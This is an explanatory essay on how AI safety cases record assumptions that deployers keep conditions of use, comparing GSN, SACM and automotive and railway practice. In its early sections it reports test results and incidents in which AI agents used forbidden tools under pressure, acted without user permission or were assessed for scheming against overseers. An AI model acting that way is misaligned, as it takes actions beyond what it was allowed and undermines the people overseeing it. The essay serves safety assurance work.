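# Assumptions about deployer compliance in AI safety cases: how they are recorded, how far they can be trusted, and how they are checked

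## Safety cases and the conditions they place on deployers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that a rulebook of approved designs gave companies little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't cover. With a safety case, the reader presumes the system is unsafe until the company's argument convinces them otherwise. Since about 2024, researchers, AI companies and governments have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

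Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and illustrate each part with a sketch for a large language model. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence comes from capability tests and from outside experts who attack the model to find its weaknesses. The scope records who can access the model (in the sketch, anyone with a free online account), which safeguards are running, and what the writer assumes about how people will use it. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be good enough.

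The writer of a safety case is normally the developer, the organisation that builds the AI system. The readers are a reviewer, who looks for faults, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a loop in which the writer sends the case to a "red team" of critics. The red team either returns it with objections or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also return it with objections.

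### Why "safe" needs a setting

Every standard definition of a safety case ties the claim that a system is safe to particular circumstances. The UK Ministry of Defence definition, which Feakins and colleagues quote, describes a system that is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines a widely used way of diagramming safety arguments, has almost the same phrase.

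A safety case needs to specify a setting because the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. A model that drafts letters for a clerk to read can do little damage by drafting a bad one. If the same model has an administrator's password and runs unsupervised overnight, the same error may wipe a database. A claim about the model alone would have to cover both situations and would probably be false for one of them. The setting can still be broad, though the writer then has more to argue. Buhl and colleagues expect many frontier safety cases to cover large numbers of people using a system in open-ended ways.

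AI developers have only begun to use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called the full safety case an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines covered one stage of training and left out deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among processes the company had already introduced, and described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The AI Security Institute's researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether the method suits a technology that changes so fast.

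More specifically, Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the AI work treats a safety case as a justification that the developer prepares for release. Older industries maintain a safety case from first design to decommissioning. This difference matters a good deal for any argument that depends on what other people do after release.

### How developers come to depend on deployers

A deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, which may be a customer or another part of the developer's own company. Developers come to depend on deployers because tests show that a model behaves well in most conditions and badly in some.

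The clearest measurements come from *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 5,874 simulated tasks. Each task gives the model two tools that could complete it, and the instructions forbid one and explain the harm it would do. The permitted tool always fails, with an error message attributing the failure to the underlying system. If the model still avoids the forbidden tool, a series of twelve messages increases one of six kinds of pressure, such as a nearer deadline, a shrinking budget or weaker oversight. OpenAI's o3, the best performer, used the forbidden tool in about 2.2% of scenarios with no pressure and in 10.5% when the runs continued to the highest level of pressure. At that level, the average across all the models was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%. When the researchers asked, the models identified the tool as forbidden more than 99% of the time,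 so ignorance of the rule does not explain these results.

These percentages are not forecasts of behaviour in use, because the tools were simulated, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and real software does not usually block the permitted route permanently. Some of the rise may also come from repetition, since a run through every pressure level gives the model up to 156 turns in which to misbehave, compared with 12 at the baseline. The result still shows that good behaviour in a short, low-pressure test is weak evidence of good behaviour in a long, high-pressure one.

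Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, found something similar using gentler methods. They gave models travel-planning tasks that ran past fifty steps without feedback, or made the tools unreliable. The models then broke more of their constraints, though nobody had pushed them to. They attribute the pressure to the agent's "decision context" rather than to the model, so two agents running on the same model can face quite different pressures. This is awkward for a developer, because it tests one model but each customer builds a different context around it.

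A developer with such results can hold the model back. OpenAI did so in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which had a fault of this family. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model would push ahead on a task without asking the user's permission and would sometimes reach for outside tools even where that might be unsafe. A developer can also retrain the model and test it again. Or it can release the model and argue roughly as follows:

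1. In tests the system misbehaved under certain conditions.
2. In tests without those conditions it did not misbehave, or did so rarely enough.
3. Those conditions will not arise in use.
4. The system is therefore safe enough in use.

The developer can improve its support for the first two steps by running more tests. Testing in its own laboratory cannot establish the third step, which is a claim about other people's offices and software.

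In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse a developer's safety case as a customer would. They played staff at RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people, which wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that this model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly working against its overseers. The team could not reuse it, partly because they read "severe harm" as more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted losses below $10 million. Reviewers had also found objections that the case did not answer. Most importantly here, Google DeepMind had written the case for use inside Google, where it could assume that its own oversight was in place. RobotCorp could not assume this, because "A customer acquires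 the AI, not the oversight environment".

RobotCorp was a small role-play exercise, carried out by a team of four over twelve weeks, but the point about oversight concerns what the published case assumed and so does not depend on the role-play. Barrett and colleagues also expect safety cases to depend more on the customer over time. An argument that a model is too weak to do harm requires nothing from the customer, but it becomes harder to make as models become more capable. An argument that a model is so well aligned that it would do no harm anywhere would also require nothing from the customer, but they know of no such case. The remaining option is to argue from controls, and in a customer's deployment many of those belong to the customer.

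Other industries already state such conditions routinely. A supplier of railway signalling equipment provides "safety application conditions", which set out the terms on which its safety claim holds and the duties of whoever builds the equipment into a larger system. Standards for industrial electronics and for cars have equivalents. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently supply such conditions with their models, and recommend that they do.

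### Kinds of condition, and two ways to leave them

A condition of use is something the developer requires of a deployer. These conditions fall into six kinds, shown in the table. The entries for purpose, users, tools and configuration follow the RobotCorp scenario, and the other two are similar illustrations.

| Kind of condition | What it settles | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Which tasks the deployer may give the system | Product code, and no general office work |
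| Users | Who may give it instructions | The product development team |
| Tools and network access | What the system can reach and change | A fixed set of permissions for submitting software changes |
| Human oversight | Which actions wait for a person | An engineer reviews each change before it enters the product |
| Configuration | Which model version runs, inside which surrounding software | Gemini 2.5 inside one named software framework |
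| Logging | What record the system leaves, and who receives it | A record of every tool call, sent to the safety team |

Conditions of use can rule out only some of the circumstances in which a model misbehaved during testing, and the safety argument then depends on those circumstances being absent. A developer can forbid open internet access, but it can hardly forbid deadlines, which were among the pressures under which models misbehaved in tests by Sehwag and colleagues.

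A condition is different from a compliance assumption, which is the statement in the safety case that deployers keep the condition. For example, "A person must approve every deletion" is a requirement that the developer imposes by writing it into a contract. The matching assumption, "A person approves every deletion", is a factual claim about dozens of workplaces. The contract may make the claim more likely to be true, but the claim can still be false on the day the customer signs.

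A deployment can fall outside its safety case through breach or drift. A breach occurs when a deployer fails to keep a condition of use. For example, RobotCorp's engineers, behind schedule, might let the agent's code into the product without the review that the developer requires. Drift occurs when a deployment changes so that the safety case no longer describes it, whether or not the change breaks a rule. If the supplier replaces Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.6, for instance, RobotCorp has done nothing wrong, but the test results describe a model that it no longer runs.

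Every breach of a condition that the case relies on is also drift, but plenty of drift involves no breach, so a developer that looks only for breaches will miss it. Barrett and colleagues allowed for this in the RobotCorp case. Its main claim lasts for three months, and after a change of model the agent may not merge code until the team has validated the new version. They also ask writers of safety cases to record how the system can change during the period the claim covers.

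### An invented example

Imagine a developer that supplies an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, to 40 business customers. Developer, agent and customers are all invented. In tests the agent took unauthorised actions when it had a pressing deadline, open internet access and no human approval. The developer releases it all the same, with a safety case that rests on three assumptions:

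- A1: The agent has network access only to approved sites. The developer's own gateway, through which the agent's traffic passes, enforces this.
- A2: A person approves every irreversible action. The contract requires this, and the approval step runs in the customer's software.
- A3: Activity logs reach the developer, except from customers who have negotiated zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer keeps no record of what they do with the agent.

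None of the three assumptions removes the deadline, since business customers will always have deadlines. A1 rules out open internet access and A2 requires approval, and the safety case depends on the agent behaving acceptably under those two conditions.

The developer can know more about some of the assumptions than others. It runs the gateway, so it can test A1 and fix any faults it finds. It knows exactly where A3 fails because it signed the agreements that make the exceptions. For A2, it knows what 40 contracts require, but it can't be sure that a person at each company looks at an irreversible action before it happens. That depends on how the company has set up its software and on what its staff do when they are busy. The developer might learn something from logs, but the customers with zero data retention send none.

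The developer also cannot simply remove A2 from the argument. Without A2, it would be relying on the gateway alone to claim safety for an agent that has a deadline and no human approval, two of the three circumstances in which the agent misbehaved.

When an assumption like A2 is outside the developer's control, people who write and review safety cases have four broad ways to decide what the case may conclude. They can state the assumption openly and claim safety only for deployments where it is true. They can require proof that customers comply, or a mechanism that forces them to. They can quantify their doubt about the assumption and carry it through to the conclusion. Or they can monitor whether the assumption holds during deployment and reopen the case if it fails.

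## How Goal Structuring Notation records an assumption about deployers

All four approaches need a written record of A2 where a reviewer will find it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to make one. It shows a safety argument as a diagram in which boxes of different shapes hold the claims, evidence and assumptions, and arrows join them. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group now maintains the notation and published Version 3 of its standard in May 2021. A diagram makes an argument easier to follow and to dispute, but the group stresses that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

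### Elements and links

GSN has six core elements. The last column of the table shows how each might appear in the safety case for the invented agent.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | G1: The agent is acceptably safe in use by the 40 customers |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below it support the goal above | S1: Argument by matching conditions in use to conditions in tests |
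| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Sn1: Report on tests with restricted network access and human approval |
| Context | Rounded box | Information for interpreting a claim or strategy, or a reference to it | C1: List of the 40 customers |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | An "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" | A2: A person approves every irreversible action |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for using a claim or strategy | J1: The agent's misbehaviour in tests depended on these conditions |

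Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. A SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs from a claim down to whatever supports it. An InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification beside it. The arrows must not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

In the agent's safety case, G1 leads down to S1, which leads down to two more goals, G2 and G3. G2 is the claim that the agent behaves acceptably when it has restricted network access and a person approves irreversible actions. The test report, Sn1, supports it. G3 restates A1 as a goal, that the agent can reach only approved sites. The developer could make this change because tests of the gateway provide evidence for it. The developer has no such evidence for A2, so A2 remains an assumption, in an oval beside S1.

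An author asserts an assumption and cannot put evidence under it, because SupportedBy arrows start only from goals and strategies. Guidance from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group allows assumptions about the system, its operating context, its users and its environment, so A2 is a legitimate use of the oval. The group also advises authors to limit each assumption to one statement and to be careful with words such as "all" and "every". A2 contains "every", so one unapproved deletion at one customer makes it false. It also contains "irreversible", which a careful author would define in a context element.

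The meaning of A2 depends slightly on where the author attaches it. If it is attached to G1, the developer is claiming that the agent is safe in a setting where A2 is true. If it is attached to S1, the developer is claiming that G2 and G3 are enough to establish G1 as long as A2 is true. Either way, the whole argument beneath that point inherits the assumption, so the author doesn't need to repeat it. A justification, by contrast, applies only to the element it is attached to. Inheritance keeps diagrams small, but a large argument can run over many pages, and A2 will not appear on the later ones. Someone reviewing those pages has to trace the argument back to the top to learn what it assumes.

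### Modules and contracts

Authors can also split a GSN argument into modules, which different organisations can write and maintain. The developer might write one module about the agent, and each customer one about how it uses the agent. An away goal lets one module rely on a claim in another. It repeats the claim word for word and names the module that contains the argument for it.

An author who doesn't yet know which module will support a goal, or who expects the answer to change, can mark the goal as "to be supported by contract". In GSN, a contract is a table or short argument that matches a goal needing support in one module to goals in other modules. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, whoever writes the contract must check that the goals match, that their contexts are compatible, that each cross-reference points to something that exists, and that the support is sufficient.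 In the group's example of incompatible contexts, one module requires a property to hold seven days a week but the supporting module covers only Monday to Friday, so the contract is invalid even if the weekday evidence is good.

In the agent example, the GSN contract records that a customer's argument about approval supports the developer's claim about the agent. It places no obligation on anyone, unlike the legal agreement each customer has signed, which requires approval. The developer could cite the signed agreements as evidence in a solution element, but they would show only that customers promised to approve actions.

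### Five ways to write A2

A developer can record almost the same statement about deployers in any of five Goal Structuring Notation elements. The choice of element determines what the developer must provide to the reader and what a reviewer must do.

| How A2 appears | What the author commits to | What a reviewer must check |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A2 helps to interpret the claim or limits its scope | That nothing in the argument beneath contradicts A2. Readers may disagree on whether to check that A2 is true |
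| Assumption | A2 is true, and the argument offers no support for it | Whether the argument needs A2, and whether it is reasonable to accept it without evidence |
| Undeveloped goal, marked with a hollow diamond | A2 is a claim, and the author has deliberately left it without an argument | Whether the gap is tolerable now, and who will fill it |
| Goal to be supported by contract | An argument in some other module will support A2 | Whether the contract exists yet, and whether it passes the four checks |
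| Away goal | A customer's module supports A2, in a setting consistent with the developer's | The customer's argument and evidence, and whether the two settings match |

A context element is the worst place to record A2. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives an example of a common error in which a context element contains the sentence "System X has no common mode failures", which the group would rather see recorded as an assumption. (A common-mode failure disables several parts in the same way.) Like that sentence, A2 could be false, and the safety claim depends on it.

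Neither the assumption nor the undeveloped goal has any evidence behind it, but they look very different to a reviewer. The working group's review process includes a search for claims that lack an argument or evidence. That search will find an undeveloped goal, and someone will ask when the developer plans to finish it. It will not find an assumption, because assumptions aren't supposed to have support. A developer in a hurry to finish its safety case therefore has a reason to record the claim as an assumption. Reviewers should ask, for each assumption, whether the author could have found evidence and didn't try.

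In the two modular versions, the work falls to the customer, and a developer with 40 customers needs 40 customer modules. GSN templates make these easier to draw, because the author draws the argument once with blanks and fills them from a table, which here would have a row for each customer. Getting the evidence is harder, because each customer would have to show that its staff actually look at an action before they approve it, and that they do so at the times when the agent is running. If a customer can show this only for office hours and the agent works overnight, its module fails the context check in the same way as the weekday module above.

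### What a customer sees of the developer's argument

A customer writing a safety case for its own operations might, in turn, want to rely on the developer's claim, G1. To do so, it needs to know which assumptions that claim depends on.

Version 3 deals with this through module interfaces, which list the elements that each module publishes for other modules to use. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group requires the interface to include every context, assumption and justification in scope for each published goal, including inherited ones. The author may publish a narrower interface, for instance to protect intellectual property, but each published goal should still come with all its contextual elements. The developer could therefore publish G1 and keep its test results private, but it should not publish G1 without A2. Version 3 also adds the away assumption, which repeats an assumption from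 another module. The working group expects authors to use it mainly in contracts, where the customer's side of the argument can be compared with A2.

This rule seems to have a gap. Scope runs downwards in GSN, so if A2 is attached to S1, it applies to G2 and G3 but not clearly to G1 above them. A developer following the rule literally might be able to publish G1 without mentioning human approval. Attaching A2 to G1 avoids the problem.

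A published assumption resembles the safety application conditions that railway suppliers provide with their equipment, but it is less direct. The customer that receives the sentence "A person approves every irreversible action" has to work out that the person is one of its own employees and that it needs to assign someone to the job.

### Confidence in an assumption

A developer may have some reason to believe A2, such as conversations with customers, and want to record it without cluttering the main argument. Version 3 provides the assurance claim point (ACP) for this. An ACP is a small black square with a label that points to a separate argument for confidence in something. That argument may be a paragraph of text, a goal in the same module or a goal in another module.

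The square can go on a link or on an element, and its meaning depends on which. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates this with a hypothetical insulin pump, whose safety argument uses the pump's design document as context. A square on the context element leads to an argument that the document is trustworthy, for example that it is the correct version. A square on the InContextOf link leads to an argument that the document is appropriate for the claim, including whether patients might have altered their pumps.

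This scheme only partly covers A2. The author can mark the link between G1 and A2, since an ACP can go on any core GSN link. But the standard allows marks on elements only if they refer to an artefact, such as a document or a set of test results, and A2 doesn't. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), are inconsistent on this point. One slide limits these marks to elements that make a reference, but the next also allows them on assumptions.

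Under the standard's wording, the developer has a place to argue that A2 is the right assumption to make, but no obvious place to argue that it is true. This fits the definition of an assumption as unsubstantiated. If the developer has evidence that customers approve actions, it would be clearer to make A2 a goal and cite the evidence in a solution.

### What a context element claims

The table of five renderings left open whether anyone needs to check a statement in a context element. Patrick Graydon, then at Mälardalen University in Sweden, found that GSN's main sources did not settle the question. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, examined Version 1 of the standard and the 1998 thesis by Tim Kelly that first set out much of the notation. One example in Version 1 has the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate", with "Control System Definition"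 as context. Graydon identified three ways to read the context element:

- It asserts that the system in operation matches the definition.
- It tells the reader which system the argument is about.
- It names a document where the reader can look up details.

The choice affects what a reviewer does. Someone must check an assertion that the real system matches its definition, because the safety claim fails if it is false. A statement of which system the author means needs no such check, since it is neither true nor false. A pointer to a document has an unclear effect, because two readers may look up different things in it.

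Graydon argued that Version 1 ruled out reading context as an assertion, because its guidance was not to use context to support the validity of a claim. But Richard Hawkins and colleagues treated context as an assertion in their 2011 proposal introducing ACPs. The proposal's overall confidence argument includes a claim that all asserted context is true. Engineers who had learned GSN from different sources could therefore disagree about the same diagram without realising it.

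The same example has a second context element, "Operating Role and Context", which Graydon used to show how the confusion could do harm. A reviewer might take this element as only limiting the situations that the argument covers, and so see nothing to check. Another stakeholder might read the document that the element refers to, find a description of how people will use the system, and wrongly assume that the review confirmed it. Graydon gave a similar example in which two reviewers each had a reason to think that checking a list of hazards was unnecessary or already done.

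This could easily happen with A2. If the developer writes "Deployment with human approval" in a context element beside G1, the reviewer might read it as a restriction, which would mean the case doesn't cover customers who skip approval. The board might read it as a fact about the 40 customers and release the agent to all of them.

Graydon's remedy was to limit context elements to explaining terms. Each would have the form "X: Y", where Y explains the phrase X, and readers would read Y in place of X wherever X appears in the argument. An author could not give one phrase two explanations in the same part of the argument, or explain a phrase in terms of itself. Anything that could be false would have to go elsewhere. When he redrew the insulin pump example, he explained "routine use" as use according to the user's guide to treat listed conditions. A context element had previously implied that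 the hazard log contained every credible hazard, and he made that claim a separate goal.

For the agent, a context element might read "Supervised deployment: a deployment in which a person approves every irreversible action". G1 would then be the claim that the agent is acceptably safe in supervised deployments, which is not a claim about any actual customer. To reach a conclusion about the 40 customers, the developer would have to add, as a goal or an assumption, that all of them run supervised deployments, and a reviewer would then see a statement that might be false.

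Graydon accepted that his rule requires more wording. He had few published GSN arguments to test it against, and said it would fail if people chose not to adopt it.

Version 3 only partly resolves the problem Graydon identified. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group still allows a context element to hold either a reference or a statement. It still bars authors from using context as evidence, yet describes a contextual statement as making an assertion in the argument. The main improvement is that the notation now includes ACPs. In the standard's insulin pump diagram, the context element describing patients and their surroundings has a square on the element and another on its link, so a reader knows that someone should have argued for both. An author can still omit the squares, which leaves the reader with Graydon's three possible readings. The group acknowledges that it has not clearly worked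 out how the new features interact with each other or with older guidance. A team that writes safety cases about deployers would do well to adopt Graydon's rule for its own diagrams.

### When someone shows that an assumption is false

Version 3 also has a notation for objections, which the working group calls the dialectic extension. A Challenges arrow, dashed with an open head, runs from counter-evidence or a counter-claim to its target, which can be any element or link, including an assumption. If the objection succeeds, the author puts a cross over the target to mark it as defeated. People often call such an objection a defeater, meaning a reason or finding that, if true, would undermine a claim, an assumption or the link between them.

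Suppose logs from customer 17 show a script approving deletions at 3 a.m. The developer adds the logs to the diagram as counter-evidence, draws a Challenges arrow to A2 and crosses A2 out. The customer then challenges that challenge, replying that the logs came from a test system with dummy data. If the reply succeeds, the developer moves the cross from A2 to the first Challenges arrow, which restores A2.

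During the dispute, the status of A2 depends on the process the team has chosen. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's example process, a challenge defeats its target as soon as it appears in the diagram, and the target recovers only if someone defeats the challenge. The group also allows processes in which a challenge raises a doubt to be resolved later. A developer should choose a process before the first dispute, because under the second kind a disputed A2 could remain in force for months.

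Defeating A2 does not automatically defeat G1. The working group leaves that decision to expert judgement and advises authors to record their reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram. In one of its examples, a goal loses one of its three supporting goals, and the experts decide that it is still valid but has weaker support. In another, a strategy fails, but the experts still believe the goal above it, which then has no support in the diagram until someone repairs the argument. The group thinks that authors will more often redraw the argument than mark each affected element with a cross.

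None of the worked examples shows what happens after an assumption is defeated, but the definitions suggest what should happen. With A2 attached to G1, the developer claimed that the agent was safe where A2 was true. Because of the script at customer 17, the safety case no longer gives any grounds for calling the agent safe there, though the script doesn't show that the agent is dangerous there. A2 is a single sentence about all 40 customers, so it is now false, and the developer has lost its argument for every one of them, even though nothing has changed at the other 39. The developer could avoid this by writing a separate assumption for each customer, so that a cross on one would leave the other 39 in place.

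A finished diagram may still contain crosses. The working group notes that any remaining defeaters may represent doubts that people have decided to accept. A reader who finds A2 crossed out therefore needs the accompanying text to learn whether the developer has dealt with the problem or accepted it.

### Two other notations

Graydon observes that Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the other popular graphical notation for safety arguments, has no context element. An author using it therefore has to put A2 in a claim or in the surrounding text. This removes the particular ambiguity that Graydon found, though he expected such arguments to become vague in other ways.

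The Object Management Group (OMG), which sets standards for software modelling, has taken a different approach. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, known as SACM, defines a data model that software tools can use to store and exchange arguments. Its designers meant it to capture every concept in GSN, but the two do not correspond one to one. Where GSN uses different shapes, SACM attaches a status to each claim. In a draft of version 2.3, OMG includes these values:

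- *asserted*: The author makes the claim and expects to support it. This is the default.
- *needsSupport*: The author has yet to provide further argument or evidence.
- *assumed*: The author declares the claim to be true without supporting it.
- *axiomatic*: The author declares the claim to be true in a way that needs no argument.
- *defeated*: Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated the claim.
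- *asCited*: The claim cites another claim, which supports it.

These values distinguish an unsupported claim that the author still means to argue for from one that the author has chosen to assume. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), which covers Version 2 of GSN, maps an assumption to an *assumed* claim, so A2 would become one if the developer moved its diagram into SACM. A context element that contains a statement becomes an *axiomatic* claim, and one that names a document becomes a reference to that document. If the developer had written A2 as a sentence in a context element, a tool following this specification would record the claim that a person approves every irreversible action as one that needs no argument.

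### What the record leaves out

In core GSN, the record of A2 consists of an identifier and a sentence. That is enough to tell a reviewer what the developer has assumed on the day of the review. Someone responsible for the agent six months later would need four more things, and core GSN has no place for any of them:

- **An owner.** Somebody at the developer should be responsible for knowing whether customers still approve actions. Older diagrams sometimes used a "stakeholder" symbol to attach a person or company to a goal, but the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group now discourages it as redundant.
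- **An expiry date.** A2 may have been reasonable when the customers installed the agent and doubtful after a year of staff changes. The oval looks the same on both dates.
- **An observable sign of failure.** For A2 this might be a run of approvals that each took less than a second. A Challenges arrow can record such a finding once somebody has made it, but nothing in the diagram tells anyone to look for it.
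- **A required response.** The developer might suspend the customer's access, ask for an explanation or do nothing. GSN leaves even the effect on G1 to judgement after the event.

SACM allows notes and labelled values on its elements, which could hold all four details, but the rules in the working group's metamodel exclude both from GSN models. A developer can instead keep the details in a separate register under the identifier A2, or use one of the tools that attach monitors to GSN elements.

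## The view that a safety claim may be conditional on deployer compliance

The developer in the invented example could deal with A2 just by stating it. The developer would then be making a conditional claim, a safety claim that covers only deployments in which the recorded assumptions are true. The claim would be that the agent is acceptably safe if a person approves every irreversible action. The developer would claim nothing about the agent's safety when a customer skips approval.

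### Why engineers accept conditional claims

Every safety claim depends on some condition. A bridge is safe up to a certain load, and a medicine up to a certain dose. Nobody expects a drug company to prove that no patient will ever exceed that dose. A developer that stated no conditions would have to argue that its agent is safe however people use it, and this agent's test results contradict that.

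A supplier also can't know every use of its product. The developer doesn't know which of its 40 customers keep backups, or which of their employees can tell a harmless deletion from a ruinous one. Each customer knows these things or can find them out, and has authority over its own staff. A written condition assigns the job to the organisation that can do it. A customer that reads A2 before installing the agent can choose people to approve actions and give them time for it, or decide that the agent isn't worth the effort.

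The developer argues that if A2 holds, then G1 holds, and the customer establishes A2. Carmakers and railways have divided the work this way for years, and both have procedures for the customer's part.

### Assumptions of use in the car industry

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it normally start from a whole vehicle. They define a function, work out how it could cause harm, and derive safety requirements for each component. A chip maker can't start there, because it sells the same microcontroller for many different vehicles. It can instead develop a "safety element out of context", a component that meets safety requirements the supplier has assumed. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

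1. The supplier assumes what a carmaker would otherwise have told it. As Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, this covers both the safety concept for the vehicle function and the design of the system around the component.
2. The supplier develops the component with the rigour of a chosen Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), on a scale from A to D where D is the strictest, and writes a safety case for it.
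3. The supplier lists its assumptions in a safety manual, with instructions for installing, configuring and testing the component. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) gives timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle as examples of "assumptions of use".
4. The integrator, which may be the carmaker or a firm that sells it larger systems, compares each assumption with the real vehicle and carries out the checks in the manual.
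5. The integrator resolves any mismatch before it relies on the supplier's safety case.

In step 4 the integrator shows that the premise of the conditional claim holds. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, says that the customer can rely on the component up to its stated ASIL only if the assumed environment matches the target system.

When an assumption turns out to be false, Šljivo and colleagues say the integrator can redesign the surrounding system, for example by adding a "wrapper" that converts signals into the format the component expects, or it can modify or replace the component. It cannot leave the mismatch in place and keep the supplier's claim. The researchers wrote their own guidelines because, in their view, the standard specifies what information an integrator needs but gives little help in using it. The part of the standard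 that describes out-of-context elements, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012) in its first edition, is also only guidance.

In a worked example from ZVEI, the analysis of one component leads to a condition on another. The software in the example must lock a car's steering column only when the car is stationary. It receives the car's speed from another control unit. If the speed reads zero while the car is moving, the lock engages and the driver cannot steer. The engineers therefore add a check, so that the software accepts a reading of zero only if the message arrived intact and in sequence. But this check can't detect whether the other unit measured the speed correctly, so the engineers have to give the designers of the wider system a requirement that the speed signal meet ASIL D. When the software is an out-of-context element, a requirement like this goes to whoever buys it.

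Šljivo and colleagues also separate assumptions that every customer must meet from assumptions that matter only to customers who want a particular behaviour. The invented developer could use this distinction to require every customer to send the agent's traffic through the gateway (A1), but require only customers that let the agent delete records to provide people to approve deletions. The rest could rely on a narrower claim with fewer ways to fail.

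The procedure is less tidy in practice. *Components taken out of context*, an article in Electronic Specifier, quotes a supplier named Stroud, who describes negotiations over which company should deal with which safety matter and recalls that companies often ran into problems in the past because they had not discussed it. Another interviewee in the article put the extra effort at 30–40%.

### Application conditions on the railways

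EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related electronics in railway signalling. Under it, a supplier's safety case includes "safety-related application conditions", which may cover installation, operation and maintenance.

Railway engineers write these safety cases at three levels, and CRR, the Irish rail regulator, has a separate term for each. A generic product safety case might cover a device that detects trains. A generic application safety case covers a type of system that uses the device, such as a level crossing. A specific safety case covers one crossing on one line. With these levels, railways in different countries can accept the same generic product without repeating the whole assessment. BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British publication of the standard's newest edition, lists this cross-acceptance as one of its purposes.

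Suppose that a supplier sells axle counters, which count wheels in and out of a stretch of track to determine whether a train is there. After a miscount, staff have to reset the device, and a reset while a train is present could cause a collision. The supplier therefore sets a condition that somebody must confirm the track is empty before each reset. The condition then moves through the three levels:

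1. The company building the signalling system uses the supplier's safety case to support its own. For each condition, it either shows that its design meets the condition or carries the condition forward into its own safety case. It can't make anyone look at the track, so it carries this one forward.
2. The railway receives the condition and has nobody left to pass it to. It writes the check into its operating rules, trains its staff, and cites both as evidence in the specific safety case.
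3. An independent assessor follows the condition from the supplier's document to the railway's rules before the system enters service.

If the railway can't meet the condition, perhaps because the track runs through a tunnel where staff cannot safely walk, it can't rely on the supplier's safety argument for resets. It has to control the danger another way, such as by sending the next train through slowly enough to stop short of an obstruction, and argue that this is enough. If it can't do that, it needs different equipment.

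The axle counter condition is much like A2, since both depend on a person looking before acting, and a rulebook doesn't guarantee that the person looks. But before the first train runs, the railway has accepted the job in writing and explained to an assessor how it will do it, whereas the 40 customers have only promised. The condition also needs to specify who does the work, because EN 50129 mostly does not. According to BSI, different people and organisations can carry out the work the standard requires, as long as the roles stay independent.

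### Scope in AI safety cases

The nearest AI equivalent of a safety manual is the scope section that Buhl and colleagues include in a safety case. They want it to include:

- a detailed description of the system and its intended deployment, including whether outsiders will receive the model itself or only access it through the developer's servers
- the changes to either that the case still covers, and those that require an updated case
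- any other limits, such as an end date, an assumption that users can't trick a safeguard into failing, or an excluded use such as medical diagnosis.

In their sketch of a case, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for a certain amount of further training. If the system improves by more than that, the developer must prepare a new case.

Buhl and colleagues expect reviewers to use the scope to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable, and companies building on the model to consult it to avoid unsafe uses. A car's safety manual is also used in both ways. Buhl and colleagues' process lacks the integrator's step, because nobody at the deployer has to confirm a condition before the decision-maker acts on the case.

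In a footnote, they add the large qualification that the developer may need to explain how it will prevent people from using the system for excluded purposes. If anyone with a free account can use the model, a line excluding medical diagnosis will not stop people from asking about their symptoms. The developer would have to build something that detects and refuses such requests, and argue that it works.

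Developers also have a commercial reason to keep the scope wide, because a wider scope means more customers. Buhl and colleagues think society would benefit too, if the safety argument is good enough. But they expect developers of more capable models may have to write cases for specific applications instead of for general release. Deployers would then face more conditions, and more precise ones.

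### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

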